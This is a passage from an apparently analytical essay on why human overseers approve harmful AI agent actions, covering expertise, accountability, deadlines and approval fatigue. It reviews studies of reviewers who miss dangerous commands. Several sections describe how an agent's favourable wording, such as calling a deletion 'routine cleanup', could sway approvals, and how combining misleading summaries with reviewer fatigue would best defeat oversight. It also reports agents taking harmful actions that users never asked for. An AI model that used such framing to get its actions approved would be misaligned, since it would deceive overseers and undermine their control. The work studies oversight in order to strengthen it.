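In the mammography experiment, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the system was wrong than when it was right, and very experienced ones were 37 points less accurate. These differences combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because the experiment had no condition without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated,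 which limits how far the result applies to real products.

Kim and colleagues included the missing baseline and found that false alarms did not change how often very experienced radiologists were certain that an artery was clear. This is the strongest result for the shrinkage view among the studies of AI advice. But the study had only three radiologists at each level of experience, and 30 ratings from three people cannot rule out an effect of 10 points or more. The two studies found a difference between novices and experts in the same direction, but their results differ on whether experts are still swayed enough to be a concern.

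The type of mistake may explain part of this. An expert can check the spot that a false alarm marks and see that nothing is wrong, but a miss marks no spot to check. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly cleared the image, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. An agent that calls a harmful deletion "routine cleanup" is closer to an AI system that wrongly clears an image than to one that raises a false alarm.

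People may also judge a case correctly and still follow wrong AI advice when they decide what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images with a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate. They combined a wrong classification with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. Because the participants were trainees, the result doesn't show what experienced doctors would do, but it does show that a study of judgements can miss errors in actions such as approvals.

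### Three kinds of expertise

These studies use "expertise" to mean different abilities, which would help an overseer in different ways. Subject knowledge helps a database administrator see that a deletion is dangerous. Knowledge of AI failures helps the administrator suspect that the agent has mistaken a live table for a test copy, even when its explanation is fluent and plausible. Practice at oversight means having judged many requests from such an agent and later learned which were bad.

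Most of the evidence that training or expertise reduces the pull of AI advice concerns knowledge of the subject. Experienced radiologists and investors followed AI advice less than novices did, and the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft may explain much of their advantage. None of these studies tested whether the same experts also resist AI advice outside their own field.

Researchers have hardly measured what people know about AI failures. In Horowitz and Kahn's sample of 9,000, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. If overseers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could leave a beginner more trusting than no training at all. But the experience index mostly measured exposure, meaning whether people had followed news about AI, could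 program or had used tools such as translation apps. It also included a two-question quiz on what AI is and which types of machine learning exist. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz correctly, and neither question covered how such systems go wrong.

Li and colleagues looked at a more relevant kind of knowledge, past experience of problems with AI. People who had experienced such problems, or were unsure whether they had, noticed something wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for people who had not. Bad experiences may teach people where to look. But observant people may also notice more faults in general, both in the study and before it, so the comparison cannot show that teaching overseers about failures would help.

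None of these experiments gave participants practice at oversight. The cadets practised recognising aircraft but not bad advice. The radiologists' early cases gave them reason to trust the AI. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues began with five correct detections to build trust in the system. An overseer whose agent is nearly always right may also learn to trust it.

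An experiment to separate the three would show database administrators requests for both deletions and firewall changes, some safe and some unsafe. Each request would be worded plainly or favourably at random, with the facts held constant. Administrators would judge requests inside their field (deletions) and outside it (firewall changes), so subject knowledge would vary while motivation, nationality and year stayed the same. Half the administrators, also chosen at random, would first study real mistakes by agents and practise on requests with feedback. A lay group would answer the same requests. Under the assumptions used earlier for a paired experiment, detecting that training halves a 15-point wording effect would take about 170 administrators with the training and 170 without.

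The deciding test would compare how much the favourable wording raises approval of unsafe requests in each group. Suppose it raises approval by 12 percentage points among lay users. If it adds only 2 or 3 points when administrators judge deletions but about 12 when they judge firewall changes, subject knowledge protects them and the shrinkage view is right within their field. If administrators approve far fewer unsafe deletions than lay users but the wording still adds about 12 points, they are safer overseers but just as easy to sway. If sentences such as "I tested this on a copy" raise unsafe approvals most among the administrators who had the training, the training has made them easier for an agent to persuade.

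## Stakes, accountability and time pressure

An administrator's knowledge of a database helps only if they apply it to the request they are reviewing. High stakes might make an overseer do so, and a deadline might prevent it. The shrinkage view relies on the effect of high stakes, and the growth view relies partly on the effect of deadlines.

### A month's income for a right answer

The best test of high stakes comes from economics. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered 1,236 students in Nairobi money for correct answers to questions that people usually get wrong. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal amount for such experiments, while others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant made in a month. The researchers set the bonus size at random for each session.

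The questions tested four biases. To test anchoring, the software turned the last digit of a student's phone number into an anchor of about 20 or about 80, using a rule that made it obvious the number was arbitrary. The student then judged whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave an exact estimate. For the other three biases, students were asked to work out the probability of cancer from a test result, choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and answer two short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

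Students playing for the high bonus spent 39% longer on the questions than those playing for the normal one, and 24% longer on the anchoring questions. Only their puzzle answers clearly improved, from 38% correct to about 48%. Anchoring did not weaken. Each extra point in the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points with the normal bonus and by 0.51 with the high one, so students with an anchor of 80 still guessed about 30 points higher than those with an anchor of 20. Given the margin of error, the high bonus may have reduced anchoring by at most about a third. A group of 68 economists and Harvard students had predicted that the high bonus would improve performance by about 25%.

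Performance on the puzzles probably improved because a second look is enough to show that the obvious answer is wrong. Thinking longer doesn't tell a student how long light takes to reach Jupiter. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. This suggests that an overseer who responds to high stakes by rereading the request would gain little. An overseer who spends the extra minute looking up which programs use the table learns something new, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much that would help.

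A prize for a correct answer is also only partly like responsibility for an accident. The prize rewarded students for being right, whatever the correct answer was. Overseers held responsible for accidents are punished only for wrong approvals, which they can avoid by rejecting more requests without judging any of them better. The students also saw the size of the bonus on the screen just before the first question, and about two-thirds could later recall it exactly. Overseers get no such reminder before the one request in a thousand that will go wrong. In that respect, the prize probably motivated effort more than responsibility usually does.

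Responsibility may be a stronger incentive than a bonus in other ways. A student who missed the prize lost no money, but an overseer who approves a disastrous deletion may lose their job and will have harmed other people. The overseer will also have to explain the decision, which a bonus does not require.

### Answerable for what?

Psychologists working with NASA studied this last difference in the 1990s, using simulated flight tasks. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which the researchers did not make a point of holding participants accountable. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

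The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. They expected the aid to make some mistakes, since they thought about 82% of its recommendations were correct, when 94% were. The correct information was on the same screen, but they were busy with the joystick, and following the aid took less effort than checking it.

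Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried to reduce the bias through social accountability, by leading people to expect that they would have to justify themselves to others. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a 2019 thesis on accountability and automation, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance.

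Accountability did less for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on highly automated cockpits in airline-style scenarios, and the accountability they imposed had no significant effect on performance. When they afterwards compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable did better. But a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, so this comparison can't show that feeling accountable improves performance.

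One explanation for the null result is that the pilots were already accountable for an aircraft every working day, whereas students in experiments normally answer to nobody until they are told to justify their decisions. If this is right, studies of lay people who are not held accountable overstate how far professionals follow a machine, but a company would gain little by reminding its database administrators that they are responsible. Alternatively, the study may have had too few pilots to detect a modest benefit.

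Another student experiment fits this explanation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. The result is suggestive at best, because each combination of conditions had only about 13 people.

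The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. That half took longer to decide, gave the agent more resources and scored worse, while the agent scored better. Accountability seems to have made them more accommodating as well as more careful. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people sometimes make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what a third party wants. An administrator whose manager bought the agent to clear a backlog may well conclude that the manager wants approvals.

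Many overseers are answerable for speed or output as well as accuracy, and a small penalty for delay can have a surprisingly large effect. In the earlier model, the odds of safety had to exceed *H*/*B*, the ratio of harm to benefit. Suppose that rejecting a request now costs the overseer *D*, in complaints about missed targets. Approving a safe action then gains *B* + *D* compared with rejecting it, and approving a harmful one loses *H* − *D*, so the overseer approves when the odds exceed

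(H − D) / (B + D).

In the example with a fifty-hour repair and a one-hour saving, the bar for approval was 50 to 1. If each rejection carries a penalty for the overseer equivalent to one hour, the bar falls to 49/2, or 24.5 to 1. The penalty is small compared with the harm, but it roughly halves the bar because it is as large as the benefit of an ordinary approval. The overseer from the earlier example who puts the odds at 32 to 1 without checking would switch from rejecting to approving.

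This calculation assumes a rational overseer, and nobody has tested it on approval requests. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly argues that, in organisations, scarce time and productivity targets push reviewers from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that accountability may erode if a computer system weakens its user's sense of responsibility. An administrator who receives a finished plan with reasons might feel that they are only passing it on. In the model, that would lower the *H* in the administrator's decision, even though the harm to customers stays the same.

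### Ten seconds per image

Time limits matter even to people who are trying only to be accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how they affect specialists using AI advice. The participants were 28 pathology experts: 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician staff member. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience.

The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate to help decide whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. The experts first did the task alone. After a two-week break, they repeated it with a working AI system that displayed its estimate, marked the cells it had detected and showed example images to explain the estimate. The system was very accurate on about half the images and considerably off on the rest. In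 each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown on half the images and no time limit on the others.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI system's influence in two ways. They used a regression to predict each expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the system's estimate, which gives a weight to each. They also calculated a reliance score, from 0 for an expert who kept their first estimate to 1 for one who adopted the system's.

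| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI system's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first answers changed to match a wrong AI answer | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

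When the system's estimate was 30 points higher, the experts' final estimates were about 12 points higher without the countdown and about 14 points higher with it. The increase in the reliance score was statistically significant (p = 0.017), so the countdown probably made a modest difference.

Some of that difference may come from noise. An estimate made in ten seconds reflects an expert's opinion less exactly, so the second estimate will tend to differ more from the first, raising both measures, even if the AI system has no extra influence. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much estimates change on their own. Relying more on advice can also be sensible for someone who has had only ten seconds to look.

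The last row of the table is the closest to an approval, because it treats each estimate as a yes or a no. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone was wrong with the system's help. The countdown did not change this rate, even though experts gave the advice more weight under it. As in the approval model, people can move towards a suggestion without crossing the threshold that determines the decision.

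But with only 19 cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a rise of three or four percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. When experts switched to a wrong answer, they missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases, however, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could be due to chance.

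More experienced experts relied less on the system. The reliance score fell by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. The countdown raised the score by about as much as one step down in experience. However, experience was not randomly assigned, and only two participants were in the lowest band. The analysis also left out the countdown, so it doesn't show whether long experience protects people when they are rushed. Less reliance isn't always better, since the system's advice led an expert from a wrong answer to a right one in 29 cases.

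Evidence from other settings is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure made people depend more on automation, others in which it made them depend less, and a study of consumer prices in which it had no significant effect on anchoring. They also point out that pathologists are normally rushed by the number of samples waiting, not by a clock on each image. People with a heavy workload can choose which cases to hurry, as can a software developer with a deadline, but a countdown on each case prevents them from looking longer at any of them.

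### What practitioners say about risk and deadlines

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of the practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they oversee an agent more closely when the task is important or risky. A smaller share, 31.8%, said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times.

Deadlines, by contrast, reduce scrutiny. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding to generate, test and ship the code without reading anything. Another often approves requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

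All of this is self-reported. Even if practitioners do look harder when the stakes are high, their decisions may not improve, since the students in Nairobi also looked harder and most of their answers did not get better. The percentages also don't show what people do when a risky request arrives an hour before a release. Important work tends to have deadlines, so high stakes and time pressure may often occur together.

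The practitioners' accounts are more useful for showing how people decide what is risky. Almost all of those surveyed (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the access was clearly bounded. Interviewees also considered whether an action could be undone. These criteria are sensible, but an overseer often learns from the agent's own request whether an action is contained, limited or reversible.

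### When the request describes its own stakes

Higher stakes lead overseers to apply a stricter standard for approval, but this protects them only if they know the stakes. If they learn the stakes mainly from the agent's description, its wording can lead them to apply a looser standard.

Two more descriptions of the database deletion disclose the same facts. One reads, "Permanently destroy 41,200 customer orders. No restore point exists." The other reads, "Trim 41,200 rows from the customer orders table. No restore point exists." Suppose the first makes an administrator think of fifty hours of repairs if the deletion is unsafe, and the second only twenty-five. The administrator has not checked, puts the odds that the deletion is safe at 32 to 1, and expects it to save an hour. At those odds, approving saves time on average only if repairs would take less than 32 hours, so the administrator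 rejects the deletion after reading the first description but approves it after reading the second.

In this example, the wording leads the administrator to expect a mistake to do less harm, but they think a mistake is as likely as before. An experiment that measured only how likely participants thought a mistake was would find no effect, even though the wording had reversed the decision. If a description also makes a mistake seem less likely, the two effects multiply. Tripling the perceived odds that the action is safe and halving the perceived harm of a mistake changes the decision as much as raising those odds sixfold.

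Perceived stakes probably also affect how closely an overseer looks. If people save their attention for risky requests, as the practitioners say they do, they will look less closely at a request that sounds minor. The wording would then reduce both the evidence an overseer needs before approving and the chance that anyone discovers the billing program that still reads the table. A deadline would make this worse, because an overseer with time to check only two of ten requests has to choose which two, and reading the descriptions is the quickest way to do that.

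Overseers do have some defences. An administrator who has rebuilt the orders table before knows that it takes fifty hours, whatever word the agent uses for the deletion. This benefit of subject knowledge is separate from being able to tell whether the deletion is safe. People can also apply fixed rules to the command itself. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root access (full control of the machine), and 23.4% said the same of deletion. Someone with such a rule doesn't need the agent's account of the consequences. But most practitioners do allow some deletions, and the command alone may not show whether a table is live or a test copy.

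Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how an action can be rolled back. This would help if the software, rather than the agent, worked this out.

### An experiment to separate the effects

None of these studies varied the wording of a request along with the stakes or the time available. A study that did could have database administrators supervise an agent in a simulated shop. They would judge sixteen harmful deletions mixed in with safe ones. Each deletion would be described in either plain or favourable wording, with the same facts. Repairing the damage from a harmful deletion would take either two minutes or forty. Half the requests would have a countdown. The software would display its own measurement of the repair time next to the agent's description for half the requests. For the others, administrators would have only the description and whatever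 they chose to look up.

To make the stakes feel like responsibility rather than a prize, the experiment should end with each administrator repairing the damage from one of their wrong approvals, chosen at random. Half the administrators would also expect to explain their wrong decisions, including needless rejections, to a senior colleague, and the other half would expect to explain their delays. Under the assumptions used earlier for a paired experiment, about 250 administrators would be enough to detect whether any one of these changes halves a 15-point wording effect.

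Besides approvals, the researchers would need to log whether administrators looked up which programs use the table. After some requests, they would ask the administrators how likely the deletion was to be safe and how long a mistake would take to repair.

If longer repairs lead administrators to look things up more often, and the wording then sways them less, high stakes protect them by making them check. If they reject more deletions without looking anything up, high stakes have only made them stricter, and a favourable description can still get borderline requests approved. The countdown should increase the effect of wording mainly among administrators who would otherwise have checked. If the word "trim" lowers their estimates of the repair time but not of the risk, it works by making the stakes seem lower, and that part of its effect should disappear when the software displays the true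 repair time.

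## Repeated approvals and declining attention

Most experiments on ordinary users last a single session of a few minutes. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to an Anthropic analysis, and anyone who approves each action by hand may answer dozens of requests a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. It assumes that by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer will be tired and keep clicking "approve". But repetition can also make people better at a job.

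### Learning needs feedback

An overseer who sees how an agent's actions turn out can learn where it tends to make mistakes. A database administrator might notice that the agent formats reports reliably but often mistakes live tables for test copies. The administrator could then approve the formatting at a glance and spend the time saved on checking deletions. Approval fatigue, by contrast, makes people check everything less carefully, including deletions.

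People can learn this way only if they find out when the agent was wrong. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from a model over repeated conversations. They adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, the model was as persuasive after giving only bad advice as after giving only good advice. The paper's warning covers only subjects that people don't already understand well, so an administrator who knows the tables may do better.

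Overseers also get uneven feedback on their decisions. An overseer who rejects a request doesn't see what the action would have done, and the damage from a bad approval may take weeks to appear. After a hundred approvals without a complaint, an administrator may correctly conclude that the agent rarely causes visible trouble, but that doesn't help them identify the request that will.

### Why a familiar warning loses attention

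Research on security warnings offers a mechanism for approval fatigue called habituation, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes habituation to an unconscious comparison. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a later warning matches that model, they rely on the model and pay less attention to what is on the screen.

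Researchers showed people warnings over a five-day working week and tracked their eye movements and brain activity. Attention to the warnings fell during the week and recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling, lost much less attention. This suggests that the warnings' sameness, and not only tiredness, contributed to the decline.

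A three-week field experiment then tested whether behaviour changed too. People installing apps on their own phones heeded warnings about the apps' permissions substantially less often over time. The decline was slower among people whose warnings changed appearance.

Alarming content doesn't seem to prevent habituation. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each. Some brain areas responded more strongly to the warnings, but in those areas the response to both kinds of image declined at a similar rate. The participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the study shows how attention fades but doesn't test how that affects decisions.

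*When information security depends on font size* notes that people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen, if it looks like familiar ones. An approval prompt for deleting a customer table often has the same box and buttons as one for listing files. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its message changed.

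### What Claude Code users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone can't show this, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent improved, or that different people were using it.

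Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent. But plans appear far less often than prompts, and people have more reasons to reject a plan. A developer may reject a safe plan because they would have built the feature differently.

The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. Incident reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well, because people file them only when something goes wrong.

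Turning off approval prompts can be a considered choice. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* adds that the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions, who also interrupt the agent more often (in 9% of turns, against 5% for new users). The newsletter describes this as a deliberate change from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users may well have learned to work this way, but stepping in afterwards can't undo a deletion if there is no restore point. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

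### One dangerous command per tester

Testing people with a harmful request that they should reject gives better evidence than measuring their approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The caption of Anthropic's results chart, reproduced in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), calls them "paid developers". They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

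Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command they were reviewing. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), so most were recognisably dangerous. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes, but even with only 200 testers in the early group and 50 in the late one, the 12-point drop would be about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

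Whether fatigue caused the drop is less certain. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the study compares different people and doesn't follow anyone as they tire. For a fair comparison, the vendor would have had to choose at random which prompt carried the dangerous command and make sure that every tester reached it. Anthropic says only that the command came "partway through each session". If the vendor timed it by the clock, even at a random minute, the fastest clickers would have seen the most prompts by then. They would be overrepresented in the late group, and might have missed the command at the fifth prompt as well.

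Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. If all the testers had performed at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Some may already have been habituated by months of similar prompts. Others may not have cared, because a disaster in the test environment would have had no consequences for them. Although the testers had more relevant skills than most participants in lay studies, they had about as little at stake.

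Anthropic examined sessions from people's own projects that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This suggests that the problem extends beyond testers. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because they work on more fragile systems.

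The study also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the same share of prompts that users reject overall, then stopping 17% of dangerous commands shows a modest ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, while stopping 5% shows hardly any.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in people performing poorly. The choice of commands also favoured the check. It missed 11% of the planted commands, but in a March test it had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Even so, only a very large bias could turn a good human performance into 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

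The vendor varied the command but not its description, so none of this measures the effect of a suggestion. The swap may also have made the danger easier to spot, since the agent's earlier messages had presumably led up to a different, harmless command.

### Fewer prompts, more bad approvals

If repetition makes people careless, asking them less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study of a simulated day with 18 agent actions, 7 of which overreached, allows a rough test. Its 113 participants were Americans without a professional software background, divided into three groups. In one, 34 people decided on each action individually. In another, 44 people had an automated reviewer that passed 10 of the actions on to them, including all 7 overreaching ones. The other 35 wrote rules in advance, choosing whether to allow,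 forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action: spending, deleting, sending or publishing, and reading private information.

People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, compared with 53.9% for people with the automated reviewer and 39.6% for people with rules. Of the 140 rules, 114 were instructions for the agent to ask, which left the decision to the person. People with rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in their group.

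This counts against the idea that showing people fewer prompts is enough to make them careful. It isn't strong evidence against fatigue, because 18 decisions in about 11 minutes are unlikely to tire anyone. (Participants in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* made only 12.) The groups also weren't fully random, since 19 of the people with rules were recruited in a later round that had only that condition, but the gap was similar without them. The study also counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, although 88% of those asked to approve each action allowed it and many people would welcome the help.

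The experiment provides weak evidence of a suggestion effect, even though all three groups saw the same description of each action. Before the task, participants said which kinds of action the agent should never take. The people with rules later approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that matched something they had ruled out. The earlier question was about the agent reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", but the prompt was only "Read your private messages". Leaving out that reminder may have changed some decisions. People may also be more permissive when deciding on a particular action than when answering a hypothetical question.

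### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record from professional work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months.

When each reviewer's history was split in half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later one. When all reviews were grouped into ten bands by the reviewer's experience, it rose from 27.9% in the first band to 42.4% in the last. The smaller increase is the safer figure because the bands seem to be based on how many reviews a person had already done. The people who review most would therefore dominate the last band, and they may always have been more lenient.

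The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than learning, because a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as carefully as before.

That inference is weak because reviewers comment mainly when they want something changed. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more. People can also have good reasons to inspect less as they learn, as did the administrator who stopped reading the report formatting.

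Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The size of the agents' changes also stayed roughly constant. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates that year, so better code remains a possible explanation. The researchers tried to separate the effects of experience and time statistically, but each reviewer's experience increases over time.

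### What fatigue does to the effect of wording

If the growth view is right, fatigue first strengthens the effect of wording, because people stop checking actions and read only the agent's summary. Once they stop reading the summary too, the wording has no effect. This effect can therefore rise and then fall while oversight steadily gets worse.

Suppose overseers who check an action approve 10% of harmful requests with plain wording and 13% with favourable wording. Those who read only the summary approve 60% and 85%, and those who read nothing approve everything. The table shows what happens as the mix of these three behaviours changes during a day. All the numbers are illustrative.

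| Time of day | Check the action | Read only the summary | Read nothing | Harmful requests approved, plain wording | Harmful requests approved, favourable wording | Suggestion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60% | 30% | 10% | 34% | 43% | 9 points |
| Midday | 20% | 60% | 20% | 58% | 74% | 16 points |
| Evening | 5% | 20% | 75% | 88% | 93% | 5 points |

A short study with fresh participants would find that wording has an effect of 9 points, as it does in the morning. That figure is too low for midday and too high for the evening, although the evening is by far the most dangerous time. Researchers who averaged over the whole day would find an effect of about 10 points and might conclude that fatigue does not change the effect of wording.

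In Anthropic's tester study, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so a more favourable description could have raised approvals by at most 17 percentage points. After 50 prompts, they approved about 95%, so it could have added at most 5 points. A description that made the danger plainer could have lowered approvals by much more, but only among testers who read it.

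Wording can also matter most in requests that people rarely see. If someone reads a plan carefully and then approves every step unread, the plan's wording in effect determines whether all the steps are approved. Similarly, if a reassuring description persuades a developer to click "don't ask again" once, the agent needs no further approval for that kind of command. A wording effect of 3 points on that choice could do more harm than an effect of 12 points on the approval of a single deletion.

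The agent's wording can also affect approvals through habituation. A request that resembles the previous fifty gets less attention, whether or not the overseer finds it persuasive. An agent that calls everything "routine cleanup" could therefore teach its overseer to stop reading, intentionally or not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. The table suggests that combining the two would work best when reviewers are only moderately tired, because an attacker who relies on a misleading summary needs a reviewer who is too tired to check it but alert enough to read it.

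### The result that would decide between learning and fatigue

Overseers may scrutinize requests less over time because of learning or fatigue. To tell which, researchers have to follow the same overseers for weeks and know which requests are harmful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a suitable method called habituation testing. Testers slip incorrect proposals into a reviewer's normal work and block them before they can have any effect, so reviewers can be tested safely on their own systems with their usual responsibilities.

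Suppose 200 database administrators each handle 40 requests a day for eight weeks. Researchers plant harmful requests at random points in the sequence, one for every 200 requests, so each administrator gets eight. They also plant safe requests that look similar. They word half of each kind plainly and half favourably, with the same facts. Half the administrators learn the next morning which planted requests were harmful, and the other half learn only when the study ends.

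Administrators who are learning will approve more of the safe requests and fewer of the harmful ones over the eight weeks, while those who are tiring or habituating will approve more of both. If they are tiring or habituating, their attention should partly recover each morning, as attention to security warnings did, and changing the prompt's appearance should also restore some of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Administrators who are learning should keep asking about deletions even as they stop asking about trivial requests.

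A study of this size could easily detect a drop like the one Anthropic reported, from stopping 17% of harmful requests to stopping 5%. It would be too small to trace the rise and fall in the effect of wording. Even if every decision is treated as independent, a comparison of the first two weeks with the last two could reliably detect only a change of about 18 points or more in the suggestion effect. Detecting a 9-point change would take about 800 administrators.

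For a company deciding what to do, the comparison between the two groups matters most. If approvals of harmful requests fall among administrators who get feedback and rise among those who don't, the company can improve oversight by telling administrators how their approvals turned out. If these approvals rise equally in both groups, feedback isn't enough, and the company has to send administrators fewer requests or stop relying on them to catch the harmful ones.

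## When the overseer cannot check the action

Feedback and shorter queues help an overseer only if a careful look at a request can show what is wrong with it. A careful look may fail for three reasons. The check may take a long time, as when a database administrator needs twenty minutes to find out which programs still read a table. The evidence may be scattered over many earlier steps that each look harmless. Or the overseer may lack the knowledge to judge. The same administrator could read every line of a proposed firewall change and still not know whether it exposes customer data.

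### How much the agent's account matters in each case

In the earlier model, an overseer approves an action when the perceived odds that it is safe exceed the ratio of harm to benefit, and a favourable description multiplies those odds by *k*. To add the overseer's own check, let *d* be the share of harmful actions in which the check reveals the problem, and suppose that it never raises a false alarm. An overseer who finds a problem rejects the action whatever the agent wrote. One who finds nothing becomes more confident, because only a share 1 − d of harmful actions would pass the check. The odds then rise to

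starting odds / (1 − d).

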